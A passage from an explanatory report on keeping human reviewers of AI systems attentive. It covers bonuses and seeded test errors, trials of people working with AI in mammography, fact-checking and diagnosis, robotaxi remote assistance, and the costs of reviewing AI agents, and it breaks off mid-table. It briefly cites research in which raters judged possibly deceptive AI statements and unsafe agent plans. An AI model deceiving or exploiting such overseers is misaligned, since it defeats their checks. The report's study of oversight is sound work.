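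Even reviewers with accurate beliefs may check too little if a mistake harms them less than it harms the bank. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models perfectly rational workers who choose whether to do a task by hand, let AI do it, or let AI do it and check the result. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong. In the paper's worked example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Under the paper's formulas, if this rose to 95 per cent, a worker would need seven times as much checking ability for any checking to be worthwhile. One worker can therefore verify everything while a slightly less able colleague verifies nothing. A manager who looks only at the team's average would miss this difference.

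The effort mechanism has less support from experiments than from theory. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick describing an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This matches the prediction, but assessing strangers in a one-off task is quite different from reviewing payments for months.

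Firms can also motivate people without paying them more. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which letting people make the final decision motivates them to pay attention. A firm may therefore gain from leaving people in charge even when the AI would decide better. For the bank, that would mean giving reviewers real power to stop a payment. This would cost no extra salary, but the bank would have to accept some bad decisions.

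If none of this produces careful work, having reviewers may be worse than having none. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated different ways of dividing complex tasks between people and machines. Combining the two could give the best economic result, but only if they improved each other's work. Otherwise the combination could do worse than either alone, because the firm paid for both.

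### How staff and tools change the bonus

The bank can reduce the bonus, c/(pq), by buying tools or training. An assistive tool that halves the effort of a check halves c, and so halves the bonus. A course that raises a careful reviewer's catch rate from 50 to 100 per cent doubles q, which also halves the bonus. According to Wharton, Cachon recommends the first approach because anything that makes inspection faster or easier improves the outcome.

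An automated check raises the bonus for careful review. In the earlier example, the check blocked 40 of the agent's 50 errors in 1,000 requests. The error rate among the remaining 960 requests fell from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the bonus rose from $20 to $96. The check is still worth buying because it stops 40 errors by itself, but the bank can't assume that its reviewers will examine the remaining cases as carefully as before.

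The bank can pay less for attentive review if it knows where the agent is weak. Suppose the agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. If the errors could be anywhere, the bank has to pay a $100 bonus on every case, for a total of $100,000. If the bank knows that all 10 are among 100 foreign transfers, the error rate in that group is 10 per cent. A $10 bonus on each of those transfers is then enough, for a total of $1,000. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative therefore advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything. The bank would still have to keep testing the other 900 cases, because an update to the agent could create errors there.

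### Putting errors in on purpose

Seeded tests address the problem by making errors more common in the queue. If the agent errs in 0.1 per cent of cases and the bank plants known errors in 5 per cent of the queue, about 5.1 per cent of the cases a reviewer sees are wrong. The smallest bonus per correct case falls from $1,000 to $1/0.051, or about $20.

Paying $20 for every correct case would still be expensive, so Yin and colleagues propose paying only when a reviewer catches a seeded error. If each check takes $1 of effort and one case in twenty contains a seeded error, the bonus for each catch must be $20, which averages $1 per case. Reviewers earn nothing extra for catching real errors, but they have to look for both kinds because they can't tell them apart. The required bonus depends on the share of seeded cases, so it doesn't change as the agent improves.

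Ordinary spot checks don't have this effect. If the bank rechecks a random 5 per cent of cases and pays reviewers for correct decisions, the agent will have been right in nearly all of those cases, so a reviewer who approved everything will still be paid for nearly all of them. To get the effect, the bank has to test reviewers on cases that the agent got wrong.

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make such cases and suggest mixing them. An organisation can alter correct outputs to make as many tests as it wants, but the errors may look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, which look natural but are limited in number. For the bank, an altered payment might have one wrong digit in the account number, while a reused one might be a refund that the agent once sent to the wrong customer.

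The method matched the precision of three other approaches for roughly 80 per cent less money on a survey taken after the 2020 US election and roughly 70 per cent less on protein data. But the labellers were simulated and responded to payments exactly as the model assumes, so these savings are not evidence of how real reviewers would behave.

Seeded tests also let the bank measure a reviewer's catch rate. Over 40 working days, a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day sees about 200 seeded errors and perhaps four real ones. The bank can learn almost nothing about the catch rate from four errors, but with 200 it can estimate a rate of 80 per cent to within about 6 percentage points either way.

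Seeding fake cases adds a modest amount of work. For every 1,000 genuine cases, the team has to read about 53 fake ones, which raises the bank's offered load from 5 to about 5.3. The software must also make sure that a seeded payment never goes out, even if a reviewer misses it.

### Fake bombs in airport scanners

Airports already use a seeded test called *threat image projection*. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb. If the screener spots it and presses a button, the software reveals that the item was fictional. It also alerts screeners when they have missed one. Supervisors can use the results to decide who needs more training.

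This precedent shows that an organisation can run seeded tests during live work, with thousands of employees and impatient customers. The tests also give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, since most will never see a real bomb. The precedent is weaker evidence that seeded tests make detection reliable. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the TSA was using threat image projection. Those attempts tested whole checkpoints, including body searches, so the failures don't show how well screeners read X-ray images.

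Screeners may come to recognise the pictures if the library is small or the inserted objects look slightly wrong, and can then score well without searching carefully. The library also contains only threats that someone has thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that a screener would spot a new kind of bomb. The bank would have the same problem with a new type of fraud, and would need to add new errors whenever it changed the agent.

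The timing of the tests may also matter. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was hard to eliminate, but that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again. The bank could try a short session full of known errors at the start of a shift, alongside tests spread through the day. Wolfe's group also found that people who see more targets raise more false alarms. If the bank's reviewers reacted the same way, they would stop more legitimate payments, and the bank would have to count those delays as part of the cost of keeping reviewers attentive.

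## What do trials show about training overseers and giving them tools?

Bonuses and seeded tests can make reviewers try harder, but lack of effort may not be the problem. The bank could also add a reviewer, run a training course or buy a better tool, and researchers have run experiments on versions of all three.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as *Hedges' g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

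The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks, two of which used AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so people could overrule the AI even when it was better at the task.

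AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so overseers now more often review systems that outperform them. They can still be useful. Suppose the bank's agent gets 950 of 1,000 requests right, and reviewers stop 40 of the 50 errors but also wrongly reject 48 good requests. Correct decisions fall from 950 to 942, but the bank is still better off if a wrong payment costs much more than a delayed one. Vaccaro and colleagues compared overall performance, which usually counts both kinds of mistake equally.

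Results also varied widely between the experiments in their average. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall, although many researchers had focused on these features. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

### Changing the number of people

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software marked suspicious areas on each scan and gave the scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces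 workload*, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening has reported results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

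*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the MASAI trial did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers at screening with AI support. DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* reports only seven more false alarms with AI support, 772 compared with 765.

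*Interval cancers* are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive, so their rate is a better test of safety than the number of cancers found. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12 per cent drop could easily be chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show only that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and the trial narrowly met that standard.

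AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The researchers assigned women at random, so both groups probably started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the difference must therefore be cancers still undetected in the double-reading group two years later. Later screening may find them, or they may be growths that would never have caused harm.

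MASAI both removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader marked images. It had no group with one radiologist reading without AI, or with two radiologists both using the marks. The marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers, while removing the second reader may have caused others to be missed. The bank therefore can't take the trial as evidence that it could safely halve its reviewers.

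The saving in staff time is also uncertain. The software left low-risk scans to one reader, and those are probably the quickest to read, so hours may have fallen by less than 44 per cent. Even if every reading took two minutes, the 48,444 fewer readings would save about 1,600 hours, roughly one radiologist's working year spread over four sites and 20 months. For a screening programme of this size, the extra cancers found may matter more than the salaries saved. Jessie Gommers, the latest report's lead author, said in a statement quoted by the health-care journal AJMC that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other tasks.

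A second experiment shows when additional people help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, paid people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were true. On all 1,918 sentences, one person was right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among five or six people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it scored only 60.5 per cent, and people did better:

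| Accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences for the AI | One person | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| With search results and quotations picked out by the AI | 75.1% | 84.5% |

When raters had no help, adding more of them raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Five people who are each right 69.3 per cent of the time would reach about 83 per cent by majority vote if they made their mistakes independently, so these raters were often wrong about the same sentences. When raters could read relevant quotations, adding more of them raised accuracy by over nine points, so people and this tool were complements in the sense used earlier.

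The table combines results from three rounds of the study, and the people in later rounds had practised more, which may explain part of the gain. But the pattern makes sense, because a vote among reviewers can't supply information that they all lack.

### Training the people who check

Training has the least evidence of the three options. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

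Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, participants lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If only those doctors were misled, they lost about 40 points on each altered case.

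The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Without it, they might have lost 30 points instead of 14. The result shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough protection by itself. Errors may also have been easier to notice in the trial than in real work, because half of the recommendations were wrong and a doctor who spotted one error had reason to distrust the rest.

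*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports another trial, completed by 58 doctors who had been trained to use language models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which fits the pattern in Vaccaro's experiments.

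An earlier American trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors who hadn't taken a comparable course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

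Comparing the two trials can't show how much difference the training made. The trained doctors in Pakistan gained about 28 points, and the untrained doctors in the United States gained two. But without the model, doctors scored 42.6 per cent in Pakistan and 74 per cent in the United States, so the Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve. The models and cases may also have differed. Neither trial gave the same model to trained and untrained doctors from the same hospitals, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the course.

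Professional experience gives some protection against an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares how tutors and people recruited online judged examples of tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and nothing else, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text, the tutors had no significant advantage. Tutors differ from online participants in many ways, so their advantage doesn't show what a training course would achieve.

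### Evidence, explanations and critiques

Jain and colleagues compared ten ways for people to check the sentences for which their AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. About 72 people tried each one. One group worked without help, and the others saw different combinations of search results, quotations, the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. They raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's verdict was right, even though raters couldn't see the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with this help and 61.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

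Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, scoring 86 per cent. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the summary might be misleading. This suggests that the bank's alert system should show reviewers a customer's account history and previous complaints, but not the statement that the refund looks fine.

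Jain and colleagues also tested a division of labour, in which the system accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and sent people the rest:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 123 |
| AI, with people deciding uncertain cases | 89.3% | 107 |
| AI, with people using quotations to decide uncertain cases | 91.3% | 87 |

This arrangement did better than either people or the AI alone, although the AI was better than people overall. It avoided the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found in such cases because people decided only about 15 per cent of the sentences, the ones on which they were more accurate than the AI.

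The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied it to questions from several fields, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The method raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions.

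They also gave people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, and people did not improve significantly on those it got wrong. They had mainly become better at agreeing with the AI, but a manager who measured only average accuracy would miss this and judge the tool a success.

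Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a more serious version of this problem. Their 416 raters worked on 3,957 items, including AI statements that might be deceptive and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. One of their tools showed three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without the AI's confidence. Their percentages imply the following results for every 1,000 items:

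| Items that three people judged correctly by majority vote | Without help | With three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI also right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| AI wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

The total barely changed, but people corrected 56 fewer of the AI's errors. On unsafe agent plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent. A second tool, which divided each question into smaller parts, also reduced corrections, though it raised overall accuracy by two points. On one group of questions, the software had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

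Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to prove that the tools caused the differences. But Jain's experiments, which gave separate groups different tools, found that showing a verdict with reasons did the same kind of harm. An organisation that buys such a tool should separately measure how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong.

AI-written critiques were supposed to avoid this by drawing attention to errors. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by another model. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform the critic alone. In their own experiment, Jain and colleagues gave raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The arguments neither misled nor helped the raters, perhaps because the raters ignored them.

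A rating of the AI's advice may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could again consult AI recommendations, which contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings from three AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

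This is the best evidence here that a tool can help people who are already trained, but doctors saw both additions together, so either might explain the gain. A traffic light based on AI models could also turn green when the models share a mistake. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two leading models were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of a person and a model (0.41).

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to encourage such thinking in people reviewing plans and drafts written by AI. People accepted faulty drafts least often with a prompt called "Assumptions" and most often with one called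 "WhatIf". The differences were statistically significant but small.

Such prompts also take time. If a prompt lengthened the bank's approvals from 3 minutes to 3.5, the load on seven reviewers would rise from 5 to 5.8, and the mean wait from about half a minute to 1.7 minutes. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently improve when their tools made people much slower.

### Training or tools for the same money

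None of these experiments compared a course with a tool of the same cost. The closest evidence comes from a later round of Jain's study, when many of the raters had more practice. Unassisted individuals judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly on the hard sentences. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than having no help.

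Practice therefore seems to have substituted for the tool. But the researchers did not randomly assign raters to practise, and weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds. A tool that helps new reviewers could still become a burden a few months later, so the bank should test it again as the reviewers gain experience.

A direct comparison would randomly assign reviewers to take a course, get the tool, get both or get neither. All four groups would review real cases mixed with the same planted errors. Some should be errors that the tool misses or endorses, because the Shi and Jain experiments suggest that reviewers with tools do worst on those. The researchers would count errors caught, good cases wrongly rejected and time per case, then measure again after six months to see whether the benefits last.

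It is hard to set equal budgets for training and tools because the cost of a course rises with the number of reviewers and the cost of software mostly doesn't. Suppose a 20-hour course costs $1,500 a year for each reviewer, including $875 in salary for the time away from the queue. If the bank spreads the $250,000 installation cost of its alert system over five years and adds $50,000 a year for maintenance, the system costs $100,000 a year. Training 67 reviewers costs about the same. Training the 39 reviewers in the earlier example costs only $58,500, so the course could be the better purchase even if it helped reviewers catch fewer additional errors than the tool did.

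The trial should also include a fifth group, for which the money is spent on more reviewing hours. At the bank's salaries, $1,500 buys about 34 hours, or 2 per cent more reviewing time for each person. A course would only have to improve results slightly to do better than the extra hours.

The trial could take as little as ten working days. If seeded errors make up 5 per cent of the queue, a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day would see 50 of them in that time. With 20 reviewers in each group, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70 to 80 per cent, assuming that reviewers differ only modestly in skill. Testing whether a course increases the tool's benefit by a similar margin would require about twice as many reviewers in each group. Even the smaller trial needs 100 reviewers for its five groups, so several banks would have to run it together.

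## How do robotaxi companies divide supervision between staff and software?

Robotaxi companies face the same choice between staff and software, and they have made it without waiting for a trial. Their taxis drive themselves but can get advice from remote staff, so each company decides how many advisers to keep on duty and how much to spend on software that needs less advice. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent seven companies detailed questions about the remote staff's work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, whose software drives trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also sent letters.

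### What happens when a car asks for help

When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops, sends its remote centre a picture of the situation and proposes a plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and makes the manoeuvre only if its software finds it safe. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone out.

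Waymo's cars request help sooner. According to Waymo's letter, they send a request whenever more context might be useful, even if the software's confidence is high enough to proceed without it. The system sends the request to an available agent certified for that type of request, who usually spends only seconds on it before returning to a common pool. In most cases the car resolves the issue before an agent responds.

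This is remote assistance, which differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes over a video link. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take over a car that has stopped or almost stopped and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

A safety monitor, by contrast, sits in the car and watches the road all the time. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told California's regulator its service uses human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators. The company has to pay a monitor for every car on the road, but a monitor can catch mistakes the software hasn't detected. Waymo's agents don't watch cars between requests, so they can help only when the software detects that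 it may need help.

### Forty-three cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. With the bank's availability factor of 5.5, Waymo would need about 385 people to keep 70 on duty.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) cites ratios for two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony AI, that a newsletter took from their earnings calls.

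| Company | Vehicles per remote worker |
|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 |
| WeRide, a year before its latest figure | 10 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| Pony AI | 20 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 43 |

China's Ministry of Transport set a much stricter ratio in its December 2023 trial guidelines, which called for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The Chinese companies' figures may count a different kind of worker, or local authorities may have allowed more cars per person.

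The number of cars per operator means little unless you know how often the cars need help and for how long. Cruise is an exception in having given a figure. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. With 15 to 20 cars each, Cruise's agents would have been busy between 30 and 80 per cent of the time. WeRide's move from 10 cars per operator to 40 could mean that its cars needed a quarter as much help, or that it let them wait longer for it.

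If Waymo's cars needed as much help as Cruise's did, 43 of them would take up between 86 and 172 per cent of an agent's time, and anything over 100 per cent is impossible. This doesn't establish that Waymo has better software, because the 3,000 vehicles include parked ones. They drive about 4 million miles a week, which averages only 8 miles an hour around the clock, so many of them must be in depots at any moment. The number of cars on the road per agent is therefore lower than 43, and Waymo hasn't published it.

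Each week, seventy agents supply about 706,000 minutes and Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides, so an average ride can take up at most about 1¾ minutes of an agent's time. If an answer took 15 seconds, that would allow up to seven answers per ride, though the true number could be close to zero.

### The number that no company would give

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven robotaxi companies how often people help their cars, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). He argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. May Mobility replied that the numbers could mislead because the companies don't measure requests in a standard way. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and said the raw number of requests isn't material because the cars resolve most of them without help.

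Waymo's point is fair, but the company could address it by publishing the rate of only those requests that a person answered. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. With that rate and the average handling time, outsiders could do the same staffing calculation for Waymo as for the bank.

Motional came closest to answering. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. After improvements to the software, about 6 per cent do. If the number of other interactions had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by almost nine tenths. But Motional gives only shares, so other interactions may have increased instead. Motional also trains the software on plans that people have reviewed, so its agents' work today may reduce the number of agents it needs later.

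### What the companies buy

The letters and Markey's follow-up questions show different priorities:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Usual shift | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours | not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7¾ hours | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | not given | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | not given | 200 ms |
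| Tesla | Texas, California | 7½ hours at the desk | not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 9 hours | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | not given | 333 ms at worst |

Training at Motional takes about 60 days. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events, must pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. Waymo suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent retrains. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for practice, and gives agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's 12-hour shifts look long by comparison, though the strain depends on how many requests agents receive, which Aurora doesn't disclose.

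Markey objects most to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. He argues that their Philippine driving licences are no substitute for passing an American test. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and leaves complex emergencies to a team based entirely in the United States. Markey's worry is reasonable for questions that depend on traffic law, but it matters less when an agent is checking whether a passenger has left the car.

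His objection about delay is weaker. Waymo's signals take a tenth of a second longer to reach the Philippines, but answering takes seconds anyway, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. The research he cites found a delay of 300 milliseconds potentially dangerous for remote driving, so delay matters more for Tesla, whose operators sometimes do drive. The low speed limit gives some protection, since a car going 10 miles an hour covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but Tesla didn't say how long its delay is.

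Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox say that their vehicles can reach a safe state without remote help if the connection fails, usually by pulling over or stopping. Markey replies that this assumes the car can do so without the advice it has lost. Zoox says it also monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if they have too much to do, it calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Taking robotaxis out of service is the same remedy as slowing down the bank's agents when the approval queue gets too long.

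### The school bus in Austin

The companies also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. He doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

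Lack of a US licence and an outdated picture from a slow connection, both possibilities raised in Markey's report, are unlikely explanations. The agent was in Novi, Michigan. The bus was standing still with its signals on, so a picture from a second earlier would have shown the same thing. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account doesn't include what the agent saw or how long they looked.

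The car's ability to reject advice may have been little use here. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, and Waymo describes one that delayed following a suggestion because a cyclist was coming. But this car's query was about the one fact its software was uncertain of. The software had been right to stop, and once it accepted the overseer's wrong answer, driving on was the logical thing to do.

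More training might have prevented the wrong answer. Waymo could also ask a second agent before letting a car pass a possible school bus, which would take a few seconds of staff time, or program the car to wait until the bus folds in its stop arms. Waiting for the stop arms would hold some cars needlessly behind broken or parked buses, but protecting children is worth that delay.

In December 2025, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, was examining earlier bus incidents, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The January incident came a month later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

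### 1,593 stops in one evening

A backlog of requests to human agents can hold up hundreds of cars, while a wrong answer from an agent affects only one. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, requests from cars at dark traffic lights overwhelmed Waymo's agents. Waymo later told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had at first refused to disclose the number, calling it a trade secret.

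Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 cars had entered the area that day, so many must have stopped more than once, although some accounts treat the 1,500 stops as 1,500 stranded cars. The cars could usually continue once they had an answer. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or tow trucks had to fetch nearly all the rest. If all 800 cars had requested help at once and each answer had taken half a minute, the 70 agents would have needed almost six minutes to answer them, even with no requests from other cities.

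Stopping is a safe fallback for one car on a quiet street, but with hundreds of cars it created new dangers. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's transport planning agency, reports that Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters going to two fires. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

Waymo changed both software and staffing, but it has been much more specific about the software. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, says the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). On the staffing side, SFCTA reports more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems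 first.

Waymo also said it had improved its ability to add staff in a major incident. But its representative couldn't tell city supervisors how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar thought the company's support was adequate for ordinary days but not for disasters. Jain said Waymo analyses demand and can add agents to match, but in December it evidently didn't add enough, or didn't add them fast enough.

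The software change should help in another power cut, but it would do less after an earthquake, when cars might meet rubble, crowds and closed roads as well as dark traffic lights. Extra agents can answer questions that no programmer expected, so San Francisco has good reason to want both. Tesla's claim that its American staff would have coped better doesn't settle the matter, because a car with a driver in it doesn't have to wait for remote help.

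Robotaxi companies also need people to answer calls from fire crews, which no software update to the cars can do. From 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, required the companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law sets a response time and lets each company decide how many staff it needs. That makes more sense than a fixed staffing ratio, as long as someone measures the response time during emergencies and not just on average. Thirty-one calls of ten minutes each would take only about five hours in total, so a few people reserved for the hotline could have handled them if nobody else was calling.

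Other governments have started to act too. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas adopted new requirements for licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. At the federal level, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance, though he conceded that it is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. He is also working on a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

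## How do companies check the work of AI agents and moderation systems?

Companies that give office work to AI agents decide which refunds, new accounts and software changes go to a person, much as a robotaxi company decides which of its cars' problems do. That decision determines much of what an agent costs to run.

### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent. Tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20 to 25 per cent. The estimate excludes fixed costs, such as cloud computing and the people who maintain the agent.

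On these figures, halving review time saves about three times as much as halving the token price:

| Change | Effect on variable costs |
|---|---|
| Halve the time people spend on review | 35 to 37.5% lower |
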